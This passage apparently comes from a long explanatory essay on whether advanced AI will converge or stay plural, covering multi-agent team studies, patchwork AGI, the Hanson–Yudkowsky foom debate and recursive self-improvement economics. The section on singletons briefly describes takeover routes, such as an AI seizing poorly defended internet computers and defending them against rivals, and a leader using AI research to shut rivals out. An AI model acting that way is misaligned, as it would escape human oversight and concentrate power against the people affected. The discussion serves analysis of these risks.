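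Kumar and colleagues compared two networks that draw identical-looking skulls. The first came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures. The site showed 15 pictures at a time, visitors chose the ones they liked, and a program altered the networks behind those pictures to make the next set. The site set no target, so a visitor who saw an egg turn into something like a teapot could pursue teapots instead. The second network had an equivalent design but started with random weights, and the researchers trained it in the conventional way to copy the finished skull.

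The networks are very different inside. The bred network uses largely the same calculations for the left and right sides of the skull. Changing one of its weights may open the mouth or make the skull wink, but the picture remains a skull. In the conventionally trained network, symmetry appears only in the final layer, and changing a weight produces meaningless distortions. Kumar and colleagues call its structure a "fractured entangled representation". It is fractured because the network stores one idea in several disconnected pieces, and entangled because changing one feature disturbs others.

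A network's history can therefore affect how easily it learns something new, even if it doesn't affect what the network does now. For example, if a model had separate mechanisms for arithmetic in calculus and in physics, learning a better method for one would not automatically improve the other.

The bred network grew from a smaller one, passed through many other pictures and depended on human taste, and the experiment doesn't show which of these made the difference. The claim that large language models have the same problem is a conjecture. Kumar and colleagues cite GPT-3, a language model from 2020, which correctly added three pencils, two pens and four erasers but got ten for three chickens, two ducks and four geese. They acknowledge that such mistakes are harder to find in newer models.

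### Learning chess and Go again

AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero are the closest thing we have to a rerun of human discovery in a whole field. Google DeepMind gave AlphaGo Zero the rules of Go but no human games, so it started by playing random moves against itself. AlphaZero used the same approach for chess and the Japanese game shogi. People had studied all three games for centuries.

The programs rediscovered some of what people knew and abandoned some of it. AlphaGo Zero found many of the standard corner sequences that Go players use, but later favoured new variations. It learned ladders, which are long chases across the board that human beginners learn early, only late in its training. Researchers have found familiar human chess concepts inside AlphaZero's network, while people who studied its games noticed that it often advanced pawns near the edges of the board.

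In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues looked for chess ideas in AlphaZero that human players lacked. They searched its internal activations for patterns associated with plans several moves long. They kept only patterns that another AI program could learn and that contained information found in AlphaZero's games but not in human games. They then used these patterns to make puzzles for four top grandmasters, including former world champions.

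After studying AlphaZero's moves in some positions, all four grandmasters got better at finding its moves. In one example, most players would take a pawn or piece with a rook and continue their attack near the enemy king, but AlphaZero moves its queen to the back row to start regrouping on the other side. Four players are a very small sample, and practice alone might explain part of the improvement. Still, the result suggests that in centuries of playing chess, people had missed some good ideas that they could understand once they saw them.

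This supports the view that the route to knowledge is contingent, but it is weaker evidence that the knowledge eventually reached is contingent too. The rules of chess determine which moves win, whoever is playing, so people and programs could still converge as both improve. The differences may also have causes other than chance, since AlphaZero learned without teachers and can examine far more positions than a person. A better test would train many copies of AlphaZero with different random seeds and check whether they differ from one another as much as they differ from human players. Chess is also unusually favourable to convergence, because every game ends with a clear result.

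### Beliefs, methods and goals

Similar representations make it more likely that two models draw the same distinctions, and perhaps overlook the same ones, but they don't determine which claims the models accept. Even if two models had exactly the same neighbours for every sentence, one might affirm "minimum wages reduce employment" and the other "minimum wages don't reduce employment". Both models might place these sentences close together because they are about the same thing.

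*Convergence Without Understanding* found that language models were most alike in how they encoded a problem and much less alike in the calculations that turned this encoding into an answer. Singer and Garzino Demo might take this as a reason to expect useful variety from a team of different models. But different calculations don't guarantee independent mistakes, since models often choose the same wrong answer.

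We can infer even less about goals from shared representations. When AlphaZero plays chess against itself, one network chooses the moves for both sides. White and Black therefore encode the board in the same way, but one can win only if the other loses.

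## Do groups of AI agents outperform a single one, and do they act as one?

When AlphaZero plays against itself, one network chooses the moves for both sides. Developers more often have instances of a language model cooperate in a multi-agent system, where they divide a task and exchange messages. If such teams can solve problems that no single instance can, AI may be developing a collective intelligence like that of human groups. But instances that work together closely enough might also count as one agent, in which case a team's success would be weaker evidence that advanced AI will be many systems.

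### How a multi-agent system works

*Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of several agents producing a financial report together. A coordinating agent asks a second agent to search for market news and company filings. A third extracts figures such as revenue from the filings, and a fourth writes and runs code to analyse the trends. The coordinator then combines their results into the report.

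Each agent is a model instance with its own instructions, tools and context. An ordinary program runs the instances and passes messages between them by copying text from one instance's output into another's context. All four agents may use the same model, in which case they differ only in their instructions, tools and context.

Some teams have no coordinator. The agents may work separately on the same question, and then a program counts votes or another instance picks the best answer. They may also read and criticise each other's answers over several rounds, which researchers call debate.

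Teams of agents can work on several parts of a task at once, but it takes computation to write and read the messages between them. Larger teams also have many more pairs of agents that may need to communicate. *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (2026) points out that networks of computers have similar problems, such as members with conflicting information and delays while everyone waits for the slowest. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) found, in tests on building web applications, that total token use kept rising as teams grew, while use per agent fell at first but rose again beyond about eight agents.

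### The patchwork hypothesis

Tomašev, Krier and their co-authors argue that AGI may first appear as a patchwork of agents with different skills and tools. By passing tasks to one another, the agents could together do almost anything a person can, although none of them could do so alone. The alternative is that one company builds a single system with all these abilities.

Their main reason is economic. The most powerful model costs too much for most tasks, so businesses often choose a cheaper one that is good enough. This creates demand for many specialised agents and for programs that send each task to a suitable one. Companies have already published protocols that let agents from different developers communicate. General ability could then build up slowly, or arrive suddenly when somebody writes a better program for assigning tasks to existing agents.

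This would be a problem for safety testing, which mostly examines one model at a time. A developer could test its own agent thoroughly and still miss an ability that appears only when the agent works with others. Tomašev and colleagues therefore suggest tracking the hardest tasks groups of agents can do and watching for stable groups whose members exchange a lot of information. They would also count a group of agents that hires people for narrow jobs as a patchwork AGI in a weaker sense, if the agents set the objectives.

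Tomašev and colleagues write that the members of a patchwork may be copies of one base model. They also expect some groups to become "group agents", as corporations do, with goals that differ from their members' goals. A patchwork could therefore begin as many agents and become one. The paper doesn't test this forecast, but experiments can show whether today's agents achieve more together than alone.

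### Which tasks gain from a team?

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with four kinds of team. In one kind, the agents worked separately and a program combined their results. In the others, the agents had a coordinator, debated as equals, or did both. The study used nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six tests. One model was no longer available for two of the tests, which left 260 combinations of model, test and setup. Every combination had the same tools and instructions, and teams had the same total computation limit as single agents.

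The results depended heavily on the task. The changes in this table are relative to the single agent's success rate:

| Task | One agent's success rate | Team with a coordinator | Agents working separately |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +80.8% | +57% |
| Web research | 31.8% | +0.2% | −35% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | −1.2% | −11% |
| Fixing software | 52.2% | −3.1% | −14.9% |
| Command-line work | 34.4% | −19.2% | +1.7% |
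| Planning in Minecraft | 56.8% | −50.3% | −70.0% |

Debate did best on web research, where it outperformed the single agent by 9.2%. On average across all the tests and kinds of team, teams did 0.3% worse than the single agent.

Financial analysis suits a team because one agent can read regulatory news while another reads company filings and a third looks at operations. The Minecraft tasks, by contrast, have steps that depend on one another. A single agent made a stone wall in three turns by looking up the recipe, placing the stone and crafting the wall. A coordinated team assigned one agent to research the recipe and another to check an inventory that everyone could already see, and only the third agent did necessary work.

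Teams also needed far more turns. A single agent took 7.2 on average, a team with a coordinator 27.7, and a team with both a coordinator and debate 44.3. The communicating teams succeeded about as often as single agents overall, but had roughly a fifth to a third as many successes per 1,000 tokens. They must therefore have used more tokens, so the researchers probably matched the token limits rather than the number of tokens used. If so, the teams used more computation and still did no better on average.

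Kim, Gu and colleagues suggest, as a rule of thumb, that extra agents tend to make results worse once a single agent succeeds more than about 45% of the time. The rule fitted 15 of the 16 combinations of model and test for software and command-line work. But the effect behind it was no longer statistically significant when they allowed for having only six tests. Luck could also produce part of the pattern, because a single agent that happens to score well leaves less room for a team to look better. If the rule is right, teams should help on fewer of these tasks as models improve, and the models in this study are already about a year old.

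### Giving one agent a team's budget

A team often beats a single agent simply because it does more computing. In *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, Tran and Kiela (2026) tested this by giving both the same limit on thinking tokens, the tokens a model uses to reason before it answers. They used questions that require several facts in sequence, such as where the director of a certain film was born.

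They expected the single agent to win because messages lose information. Let Y be the correct answer, C everything in one agent's context, and M a message written from that context. A result called the data processing inequality then gives

I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M)

where I measures how much one thing tells us about another. Suppose an agent finds two directors with the same name but mentions only one in its message. The next agent can't recover the other from the message, whereas a single agent still has both in its context. The inequality doesn't show that teams are always worse, because agents may collect new information of their own, and a single agent may not use its whole context well.

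Tran and Kiela compared a single agent with five kinds of team, using four models and two sets of questions. With 1,000 thinking tokens, the single agent averaged 41.8% and the best kind of team 38.8%. With 10,000, they were almost equal, at 42.6% and 42.3%. Teams were ahead when the limit was only 100 tokens, which is too few for useful reasoning. On the harder questions, with 5,000 tokens, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 47.0% as a team using debate and 41.9% as a single agent. Telling the single agent to analyse the question at greater length raised its score to 45.5%, so part of the team's advantage probably came from extra thinking.

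*At Equal Inference Cost, Multi-Agent Structure Does Not Beat a Single Frozen Agent* (2026) found a similar result on household tasks in a text-based game. It first used an automatic search to improve both a single agent and a team. With the same number of model calls, the team solved 1.5 percentage points more of the tasks, which could easily be chance. When the team had two to three times as much computing, both solved 73.9% of the tasks.

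Teams have a clearer advantage on long tasks. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (Anchan and Sen, 2026) argues that researchers disagree about teams because they study different bottlenecks. A single agent makes more mistakes as its context fills up. A team can give each part of the task to an agent with a fresh context, but it loses some information at every handoff.

They illustrate this with an agent that checks a list of transactions. A fresh agent fails on about 1% of transactions, but the failure rate rises to 5% by the 22nd transaction and 19% by the 100th. Each handover to a new agent reduces the chance of overall success by about 2%. On these figures, a single agent would check 20 transactions without a mistake 57% of the time, while a relay of agents checking five each would do so 71% of the time. With 100 transactions, the relay would succeed 16% of the time and the single agent about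 once in 50,000 attempts.

Anchan and Sen then ran a real version of the task with a small open model. They measured how quickly its accuracy fell and how much each handover hurt performance, and predicted that the relay would do better at 20, 50 and 100 transactions. It did, with a success rate within 9 percentage points of the prediction each time. They tested only one model on one task, and they tried nothing shorter than 20 transactions, although they predicted that the relay would start to do better at about 10.

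They also cite a team that solved a million-step puzzle without an error by giving each step to fresh agents that voted on the answer. In another study they cite, an expert's way of dividing a task raised GPT-5's score from 57.0 to 96.5, but six automatic methods of organising teams nearly always did worse than a simple vote among repeated answers. So teams can do things that a single agent can't, at least on long tasks that somebody has divided well.

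### Are different models better than copies?

Copies of one model working as a team have different contexts but the same weights, so they tend to make the same mistakes. *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) measured the effect of this in debates among 30 agents. On a set of hard general-knowledge questions, 30 copies of one model were equivalent to only 1.12 independent agents, and 30 agents running on a mixture of models were equivalent to 1.34. On maths problems, the figures were 1.79 and 2.25. Mixing models helped on all three of the study's tests, but 30 agents were never equivalent to as many as three independent ones.

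More variety can also mean less ability, as it did with Hong and Page's problem solvers. Kim, Gu and colleagues tried 13 mixed teams on web research. Those with a coordinator scored 12.6 percentage points lower on average than teams using only the stronger model. Mixed teams that debated scored 2.0 points higher, but mostly because of the stronger model.

*PACE* (2026) re-examined a debate method that randomly chose GPT-4o-mini or Llama 3.1 70B for each response. The mixture always beat the average of the two single-model teams, but not always the better one. The second comparison matters more to a developer who already knows which model is better. The table of these results doesn't include the amount of computing used.

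Which model takes which role can matter more than which models are mixed. *Specialize Roles, Mix Deployments* (2026) had one model plan a task and another carry it out, then compared the pair with single-model teams at the same cost. On software problems, one pair scored 44 points above this baseline, but 8.1 points below it when the roles were reversed. *Which Models Work Well Together?* (2026) found that teams chosen for both ability and different errors beat teams chosen for ability alone. *Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity* (2026) found that only variety among correct lines of reasoning reliably helped. Copies of the best model are therefore a sensible default, and a mixed team is worth trying when the models are about equally good or have strengths that suit different jobs.

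### Is there a group inside one model?

A single instance may be able to get some of the benefits of debate. In *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought*, Kim, Lai and colleagues (2026) compared how two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, and several ordinary models worked through 8,262 problems. Reasoning models write out a long chain of working before they answer. In one chemistry problem, DeepSeek-R1 proposed an idea, objected to it and tried another. DeepSeek-V3, an ordinary model with the same base model, went straight to a wrong answer.

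A separate model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, checked whether the working included questions and answers, changes of perspective, disagreements and attempts to reconcile them. After controlling for the problem and the length of the working, DeepSeek-R1's was about 35 percentage points more likely than DeepSeek-V3's to include questions that it went on to answer, and 21 points more likely to include a change of perspective. Gemini also estimated the number of "voices" in the working and assigned each a personality and a field of expertise. To check these estimates, the researchers gave it transcripts of human debates with the speakers' names removed, and its count of speakers correlated at 0.86 with the true number.

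To test whether conversation improves reasoning, the researchers changed the internal activity of a smaller model trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's internal activity into thousands of simpler patterns, called features. One feature was active on words such as "Oh!" when a speaker expressed surprise or realisation. The researchers strengthened it while the model worked on 1,024 number puzzles, such as making 32 from 25, 30, 3 and 4, and accuracy rose from 27.1% to 54.8%. Pushing the feature the other way reduced accuracy to 23.8%.

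They also rewarded a small model only for correct answers in the right format, and it began to question and disagree with itself more often. In another experiment, they first trained models on either conversations or monologues that solved the same problems. After 40 steps of further training, the model that started with conversations solved about 38% of the puzzles, compared with 28% for the one that started with monologues.

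The steering experiment is good evidence that something about the surprise feature helps, but it doesn't show that a conversation is responsible. Strengthening that feature raised accuracy by nearly 28 percentage points, whereas strengthening a randomly chosen conversational feature raised it by only about 4 points more than strengthening an unrelated one. A word like "Oh!" may simply make the model stop and check its work. Checking did increase, but the researchers' statistical analysis attributed only about a fifth of the gain to checking and similar habits. Evans and colleagues, two of whom also worked on this study, say that conversation causally explains reasoning models' advantage on hard problems. An intervention on one small model and one kind of puzzle isn't enough to support that claim.

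Even if writing a dialogue does improve reasoning, the text needn't come from a group of minds. A reader could correctly count five voices in a novelist's dialogue, but it would still have one author. The voices in a model's reasoning also share one context, so none has information that the others lack, and none can keep working on an idea after the text has moved on, as a stubborn scientist can. Kim, Lai and colleagues decline to say whether the reasoning is a discussion among simulated people or one mind simulating a discussion, but for counting agents, the simpler description is one instance that has learned to argue with itself.

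### When do many instances form one agent?

Separate instances raise the opposite question, because many of them may act as one. Shared goals, shared memory and coordinated actions all affect whether they do.

We can test for shared goals by giving an instance a choice between doing well at its own job and helping the group. Arbel and colleagues' twins count as one agent only if they share goals. Two instances bargaining with each other, one for a buyer and the other for a seller, would fail this test even if they had identical weights. The agents writing the financial report would probably pass it, at least until the report was finished.

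Shared memory makes it easier to act as one, but it comes in degrees. Members of a team usually see only one another's messages, and Kim, Gu and colleagues cite earlier work in which agents' pictures of their surroundings overlapped by only 34% after ten interactions. People forget most of what they experience, yet each remains the same person. In Anchan and Sen's relay, only one agent works at a time, and each starts from the previous one's summary. We could equally call this a single agent that regularly clears its context and keeps notes, and some developers already build such agents. The advantage on long tasks therefore comes from fresh contexts and doesn't require agents that are separate in any other sense.

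Agents can coordinate without sharing a goal, so coordination alone doesn't show that a group is acting as one. Drivers keep to the same side of the road while going to different places. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, showed that language models can develop such conventions. They repeatedly paired agents at random, in populations of 24 to 200, and asked both to choose a name from a list. The agents gained points if they chose the same name and lost points if they didn't. Each agent had a record of only its own recent rounds and no information that it belonged to a larger group.

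The populations nevertheless settled on a common name without a leader. Some names won more often than others even when individual agents had shown no initial preference for them, so testing a single agent would not have revealed the group's bias. A small number of agents that always chose a different name could also get the rest to adopt it. But each agent gained by matching its partner and had to give up nothing for the group, so the population's shared habit fell far short of a shared goal.

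The same caution applies to social networks for AI agents. Evans and colleagues describe one such network, Moltbook, as an early glimpse of a society with billions of interacting minds. If thousands of agents there posted the same opinion or ambition, the reason might only be that models tend to write alike. It would be better evidence of a group agent if they divided up a task, kept shared records, and gave up individual benefits for a common result.

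A group of distinct members can also be a single agent. Evans and colleagues point out that a corporation acts in ways that no member fully controls, and that a court can function regardless of who the judge is. We could test a team of AI agents by replacing one member with an instance of a different model. If the team kept pursuing the same goal, and corrected the new member when it worked against that goal, the goal would belong more to the team's organisation than to any one set of weights. The team could then be one agent that runs on many models.

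## Would competition leave one dominant AI system or several?

A team of agents may pursue a single goal and still be one of many such teams run by rival companies. How many leading models there are, and how many people control them, depends largely on whether a developer that gets ahead can stay ahead. Two bloggers argued about this at length well before ChatGPT existed.

### The Hanson–Yudkowsky debate

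The economist Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist best known for warning that advanced AI could be catastrophic, debated whether an AI could improve itself so fast that it would soon overtake everything else, which they called "foom." *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) reprints their exchanges, held online in late 2008 and in person in 2011. Hanson thought there was less than a 1% chance that a single hand-coded AI would go from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful without warning, while Yudkowsky put the chance above 10%.

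Hanson asked readers to imagine a company called UberTool that uses its tools to make better tools, keeps the main improvements to itself, and plans to reveal itself only once it can dominate most industries. The closest real example he knew was Douglas Engelbart, whose team publicly demonstrated the computer mouse, hypertext and video conferencing in 1968. Engelbart also wanted his team to use its tools to build better ones, but he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team broke up. Hanson's explanation was that an effective tool takes thousands of small insights as well as a few key ones, and the small ones usually come from a large community of builders and users.

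Hanson expected AI to develop in the same way. He distinguished a system's architecture, its most basic design, from its content, the many small parts that it accumulates. Content includes facts and anything else that helps a system notice what matters. If ability comes mostly from content, developers with common standards can copy and trade it, and the whole industry improves together. One project could get far ahead only through a long series of powerful insights into architecture. Twenty insights that each doubled a system's effectiveness would improve it about a millionfold (2 to the power of 20), and he thought even that would be nowhere near enough. He saw no sign of such a series in AI research.

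Yudkowsky argued that improvements would stay where they were made. AIs with different designs would store what they learned in incompatible forms, so an AI could more easily rewrite its own code than sell the improvement to another. Each gain would then help the same AI find the next one. He compared this to a nuclear chain reaction, which grows explosively if each split atom causes, on average, even slightly more than one further split. He also doubted that there would be many specialised AIs able to match people only in combination. A machine that could replace a research biologist would need skills useful in other jobs, so it could learn those jobs as well.

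### How the predictions have fared

Hanson and Yudkowsky each got some important things wrong. Hanson admired Cyc, a project to enter common-sense knowledge into a computer by hand, and thought software copies of human brains would probably arrive before hand-coded AI. Yudkowsky rejected neural networks because nobody understood how they worked, but all leading AI models are now neural networks.

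People who have since assessed the debate disagree about who did better. Those who favour Hanson point out that the industry settled on a common design, the transformer, and that an improvement to one company's transformer usually works in another's. Progress has also depended heavily on more computing power and more training text, which is a kind of content. No small project has used a secret idea to get far ahead of everyone else.

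Yudkowsky's defenders reply that Hanson expected AI to need much separate engineering for different skills, whereas one fairly simple design learned hundreds of skills at once. General models now beat many tools built for particular jobs. Companies also train most new models from scratch instead of buying parts of other companies' models. Yudkowsky was also partly right that different AIs' thoughts would be incompatible, since merging works reliably only for models with a recent common ancestor. This incompatibility has mattered less than he expected because companies can copy one another's methods and train on one another's outputs.

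Yudkowsky also named some outcomes that would count against his view. He thought it possible but unlikely that programmers would push an AI fairly smoothly up to average human ability while the AI did little to improve itself. He ruled out that such an AI would then keep improving smoothly past the level of a very smart person without an intelligence explosion. The history so far looks more like the case he thought unlikely. Researchers are only now able to test whether the smooth progress can continue.

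Hanson was closer to the truth about how improvements spread, and Yudkowsky about how general each system would be. Several rivals now each sell a general model, an outcome neither of them described.

### Drexler's world of services

Eric Drexler, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, argued in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) that it made more sense to think of AI systems as providing services, such as translation. He objected that people usually imagined advanced AI as a mind with goals of its own. One of those services could be developing new services. AI could then speed up AI research without any single system rewriting itself, because the improvements would be spread across many tools and the people using them.

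Together, these services could eventually do anything a general agent could. Agents would be one product among many rather than the source of progress. Drexler argued that developers could best build broad abilities by combining narrower ones, and that competing services could check one another. He didn't claim that this world would be safe, since the same services could help somebody build a dangerous agent.

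By 2023, readers disagreed about whether GPT-4, then the leading model, supported Drexler's view. His critics said that three big companies each had one big model, which was nothing like a market in specialised parts. Every copy of GPT-4 had the same training, and an update reached all the copies at once. Drexler's defenders answered that GPT-4 was exactly the kind of bounded service he had described. It did what a user asked and stopped, and its copies didn't work together towards a long-term goal. The critics replied that everybody had always expected AIs to be copied, so the number of copies proved nothing.

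The two sides were mostly counting different things. The critics were right that there were few models, and that each was much more general than in Drexler's picture. His defenders were right that millions of separate conversations with GPT-4 did not form a single agent. The defenders' point is less certain for newer models, because developers now run instances for long periods and in teams.

### Why there are several leading developers, but not many

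In 2008 Hanson listed conditions that would help the best competitor pull far ahead and conditions that would hold it back, and Yudkowsky agreed with the list. A leader benefits if quality depends on a few crucial choices, if each win makes the next one easier, or if customers all want to use the same product. Its rivals benefit if information leaks, if everyone uses the same standards, or if customers have different needs.

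The cost of training favours a small number of models. Suppose a company spends $1 billion training a model, and each answer then costs one cent to produce. If the company sells 100 billion answers, training adds one cent to the cost of each, for a total of two cents. A rival that spends the same on an equally good model but sells only 10 billion answers has a cost of 11 cents each. The larger company can charge less, take the rival's customers and lower its own cost per answer further. With no other forces at work, one supplier would eventually serve the whole market.

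However, matching an existing AI model costs less than being the first to build it. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that the computing needed to train a model of a given ability falls by two-thirds each year. If the price of computing stayed the same, a training run that cost $900 million today would cost $300 million in a year and $100 million in two. Followers can also skip some of the leader's failed experiments. The paper cites another estimate that about 90% of the computing OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went to experiments and 10% to final training runs.

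Employees carry knowledge between companies as well. The leading developers' total staff grew two- to threefold a year from 2023 to 2025. If a company doubles its staff in a year, at least half of its employees are new by the end of it, and anyone who came from a rival knows something about what worked there.

Customers also want different things. One may want the model that writes the best code, another the cheapest translator, and a third a model it can run on its own computers so that its documents never leave the building. A company can survive by being best at one of these even if a rival has a better model overall.

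These forces make it easy to reach last year's standard but expensive to stay at the front. The computing used to train notable models has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010, so a company that spends the same amount every year soon falls behind. As Cunningham and colleagues note, developers pay for most of this with investors' money rather than revenue. The number of leading companies therefore depends partly on how many investors are willing to support. If investors lost patience, the market could shrink to one or two companies even without a scientific breakthrough.

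### How long does a lead last?

The research institute Epoch AI combines the results of many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. According to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), GPT-4 had the highest score for roughly a year after its release in March 2023, and no model since has led for as long. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the lead has changed hands 17 times since Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4 in February 2024. By mid-2026, the median time a model held the lead was about seven weeks.

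Seventeen changes of leading model don't mean 17 changes of leading company. Epoch AI lists the reasoning models that set records on the index, beginning with these four:

| Model | Company | Release date | Score | 90% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | OpenAI | September 2024 | 136.6 | 133.0–138.0 |
| o1 | OpenAI | December 2024 | 142.7 | 140.9–143.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Google DeepMind | March 2025 | 144.6 | 142.6–147.3 |
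| o3 | OpenAI | April 2025 | 147.1 | 145.3–148.5 |

OpenAI replaced its own model in the first of these changes. In the other two, the models' confidence intervals overlap, so the new leader may not have been better. The highest score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, or about two points every seven weeks, while the interval for o3 alone is about three points wide. The number of lead changes is therefore a poor guide to which company is best at any moment. It is better evidence that the leading companies are close together and that none has been steadily widening its lead.

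Models with open weights are not far behind either. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* found that the best open models that could run on a consumer graphics card were a year or less behind the frontier on several measures. The best open models overall must be at least as close, since they are chosen from a group that also includes larger models. Epoch AI concludes that a company would struggle to keep a market advantage if it stopped improving its models. But models now improve a lot in a year. Fourteen points on the index is nearly the difference between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and Claude Opus 4.8, released in 2026.

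These comparisons also leave out models that companies haven't released. UberTool planned to keep its best tools for its own research, and an AI company that did the same could have a much larger lead than public rankings showed. Open models limit the leaders' advantage only as long as somebody with enough money keeps training and releasing them.

### Could AI research by AI turn a lead into a singleton?

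Having the best model for seven weeks doesn't give a company the power to stop its rivals. Bostrom's singleton requires control at the highest level, so to become one, a leader would have to get much further ahead and then use its advantage to keep others from catching up. The most discussed way to get that far ahead is to have AI do AI research. A better model would help its developer build the next model sooner, and that model would help even more.

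Cunningham and colleagues ask how strong this loop must be to keep accelerating without more people or computing power. In their model, it does so if

r × e × s > 1

Here e is the proportional increase in research effort from a model that scores one point higher on Epoch's index. The return to research, r, is the percentage by which algorithmic efficiency eventually rises when research effort rises by 1%, and s is the number of index points gained when the natural logarithm of algorithmic efficiency rises by one.

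They estimate that research effort and algorithmic efficiency have both been roughly tripling each year, which makes r about 1. Data on past models put s at about 6.5, so the loop sustains itself if e is more than 1/6.5, or about 0.15. A model that scores one point higher would have to make research about 15% more productive. That would eventually make algorithms about 15% more efficient, which would raise the next model's score by about one point, and the process could repeat.

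They roughly estimate the real figure at 9%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out when there was no conclusive evidence that AI made engineers faster. In 2026, Anthropic staff estimated that Claude had made them about four times as productive, and a fourfold gain over 16 points is 9% per point. At that rate, one point of progress leads to a little over half a point more, then about a third of a point, and so on, adding about 1.3 points in total before the effect runs out. To reach the threshold, the gain over those 16 points would have to be at least ninefold.

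The fourfold figure is probably too high, because people are poor judges of their own productivity. Technical workers surveyed by METR, a research organisation that measures AI abilities, reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. Even a twofold gain would be only about 4% per point. Helping engineers with their tasks also increases total research effort by less than it increases their output, since research needs computing power as well as labour.

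But the threshold is uncertain too. Cunningham and colleagues also cite an estimate that algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year, not threefold. If research effort still tripled, r would be about 2.1 and the threshold would fall to about 7%, below their 9% estimate. Changing one disputed input can therefore reverse the conclusion. They conclude that the loop is probably not self-sustaining yet but is getting stronger.

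Other figures from the developers suggest that it is getting stronger, though none measures e directly. Anthropic reported that the amount of code its engineers merged per day rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. In its comparison of research decisions, Claude Mythos Preview beat human researchers 64% of the time, up from 50% for the Claude models of 2025. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used to run models for coding had grown a hundredfold in six months. But more code doesn't necessarily mean more discoveries, and a company may use more computing for coding simply because it can now delegate more of that work. Companies also choose which figures to publish.

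Even a loop above the threshold might not stay there. AI could write code much faster but still have to wait for experiments on a limited number of chips. Some improvements also have low limits. A program that already uses half of a chip's capacity can get at most twice as fast. Progress might also be confined to tasks that a computer can check, such as programming and mathematics. A company with a huge lead in those would not necessarily know how to run an economy or win a war.

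### What rivals could do during an acceleration

Faster progress can turn a small lead in time into a large lead in ability. Suppose one company is seven weeks ahead of its closest rival. If models improve by 14 points a year, the rival's model is about two points worse. If both companies progressed ten times as fast, the same seven-week lag would put the rival's model about 19 points behind, which is more than the difference between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8. Cunningham and colleagues warn that providers with slightly different technical skill could end up with very different amounts of power.

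The rival would still reach the leader's old position seven weeks later, unless something stopped it. Whether a singleton emerged would therefore depend on how the leader used its temporary advantage. Yudkowsky suggested that an AI might take over poorly defended computers on the internet and then defend them against other AIs. A company could instead use its higher profits to buy up the supply of chips. Either would slow the rival down, so the leader's lead in time would grow as well.

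Hanson objected that a developer depends on the rest of the economy for chips, electricity and customers, and that its suppliers and government would notice if it began to dominate everyone else. Political resistance can already slow the industry. According to Cunningham and colleagues, at least 20 American data centre projects were cancelled in the first three months of 2026 because of local opposition. However, a government that noticed a company pulling ahead might take control of its AI instead of stopping it. Cunningham and colleagues add that rapid change could give political leaders a temporary burst of power, which they might use to capture institutions. AI could then have one controller even if many companies still existed in name.

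A singleton could also form without a race, and without any AI being far ahead of the others. Governments might agree on a world authority to oversee AI, or rival developers might merge. Hanson noted that competitors who own large shares in one another have less reason to care which of them wins.

### Why several owners may still have similar models

Competition could leave five leading companies whose models know much the same things. Rival models already give similar answers, partly because the forces that keep the companies close in ability also make their models alike. For example, when the leader's new training method leaks to the four followers, it narrows the gap in ability and removes one of the differences between the models.

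Variety can also make a balance of power harder to maintain. Yudkowsky added to Hanson's list that the more differently competitors design their systems, the more unequal their results will be. A company that found a completely new way to build AI would add more variety to the field than another company using a transformer. But if the new method worked much better and nobody could copy it, that company would also be the most likely to get far ahead of the others.

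Differences in demand are a better source of lasting variety, because a company that serves hospitals has a reason to know things that a games company doesn't. But both may build their products on the same general model and add only their own instructions and documents. If 10,000 organisations each run their own copy of one open-weight model, each controls its copy and nobody can switch off all of them, but every copy has the same errors from training until somebody retrains it.

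## Does using AI narrow the human variety it learns from?

A widely used model can influence its successors through the people who use it, because the next version's training text includes writing that people produced with the old one's help. Suppose a student asks a chatbot for a metaphor for time, gets a river, and uses it in an essay she posts online. If thousands of others do the same, river metaphors become slightly more common in the text a developer collects for the next model, and the next student is even more likely to get one.

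The loop can break at any step. The student may reject the river metaphor as a cliché, the developer may leave her essay out of the training data, or somebody who has never used a chatbot may publish a better metaphor. Researchers have mostly studied these steps separately.

### Models as a cultural technology

Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025) argue in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* that we should think of large models less as intelligent agents than as a way for people to use what other people have made, as they do with writing, print and internet search. Somebody who asks a chatbot for help with a cover letter is drawing on what thousands of earlier applicants wrote. The paper also compares models with markets. A model loses detail when it compresses a huge amount of text, just as a price does when it compresses a huge amount of information about an economy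 into one number.

AI models tend to be most accurate about situations that are common in their training data and least accurate about rare or new ones, so they could make culture more uniform. But they could also help people find connections between distant fields that no single reader would notice, and developers could have models with different perspectives debate one another. Farrell and colleagues leave open which effect will be larger.

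Their claim that models aren't agents looks less secure now that developers run them unattended on long tasks. But the loop can occur whether or not models are agents, since a library also affects what its readers write. A model that millions of people consult resembles the fully connected groups in Derex and Boyd's remedy experiment, where everybody could copy the best answer so far and nobody explored the alternatives.

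### Scientists gain, but their topics cluster

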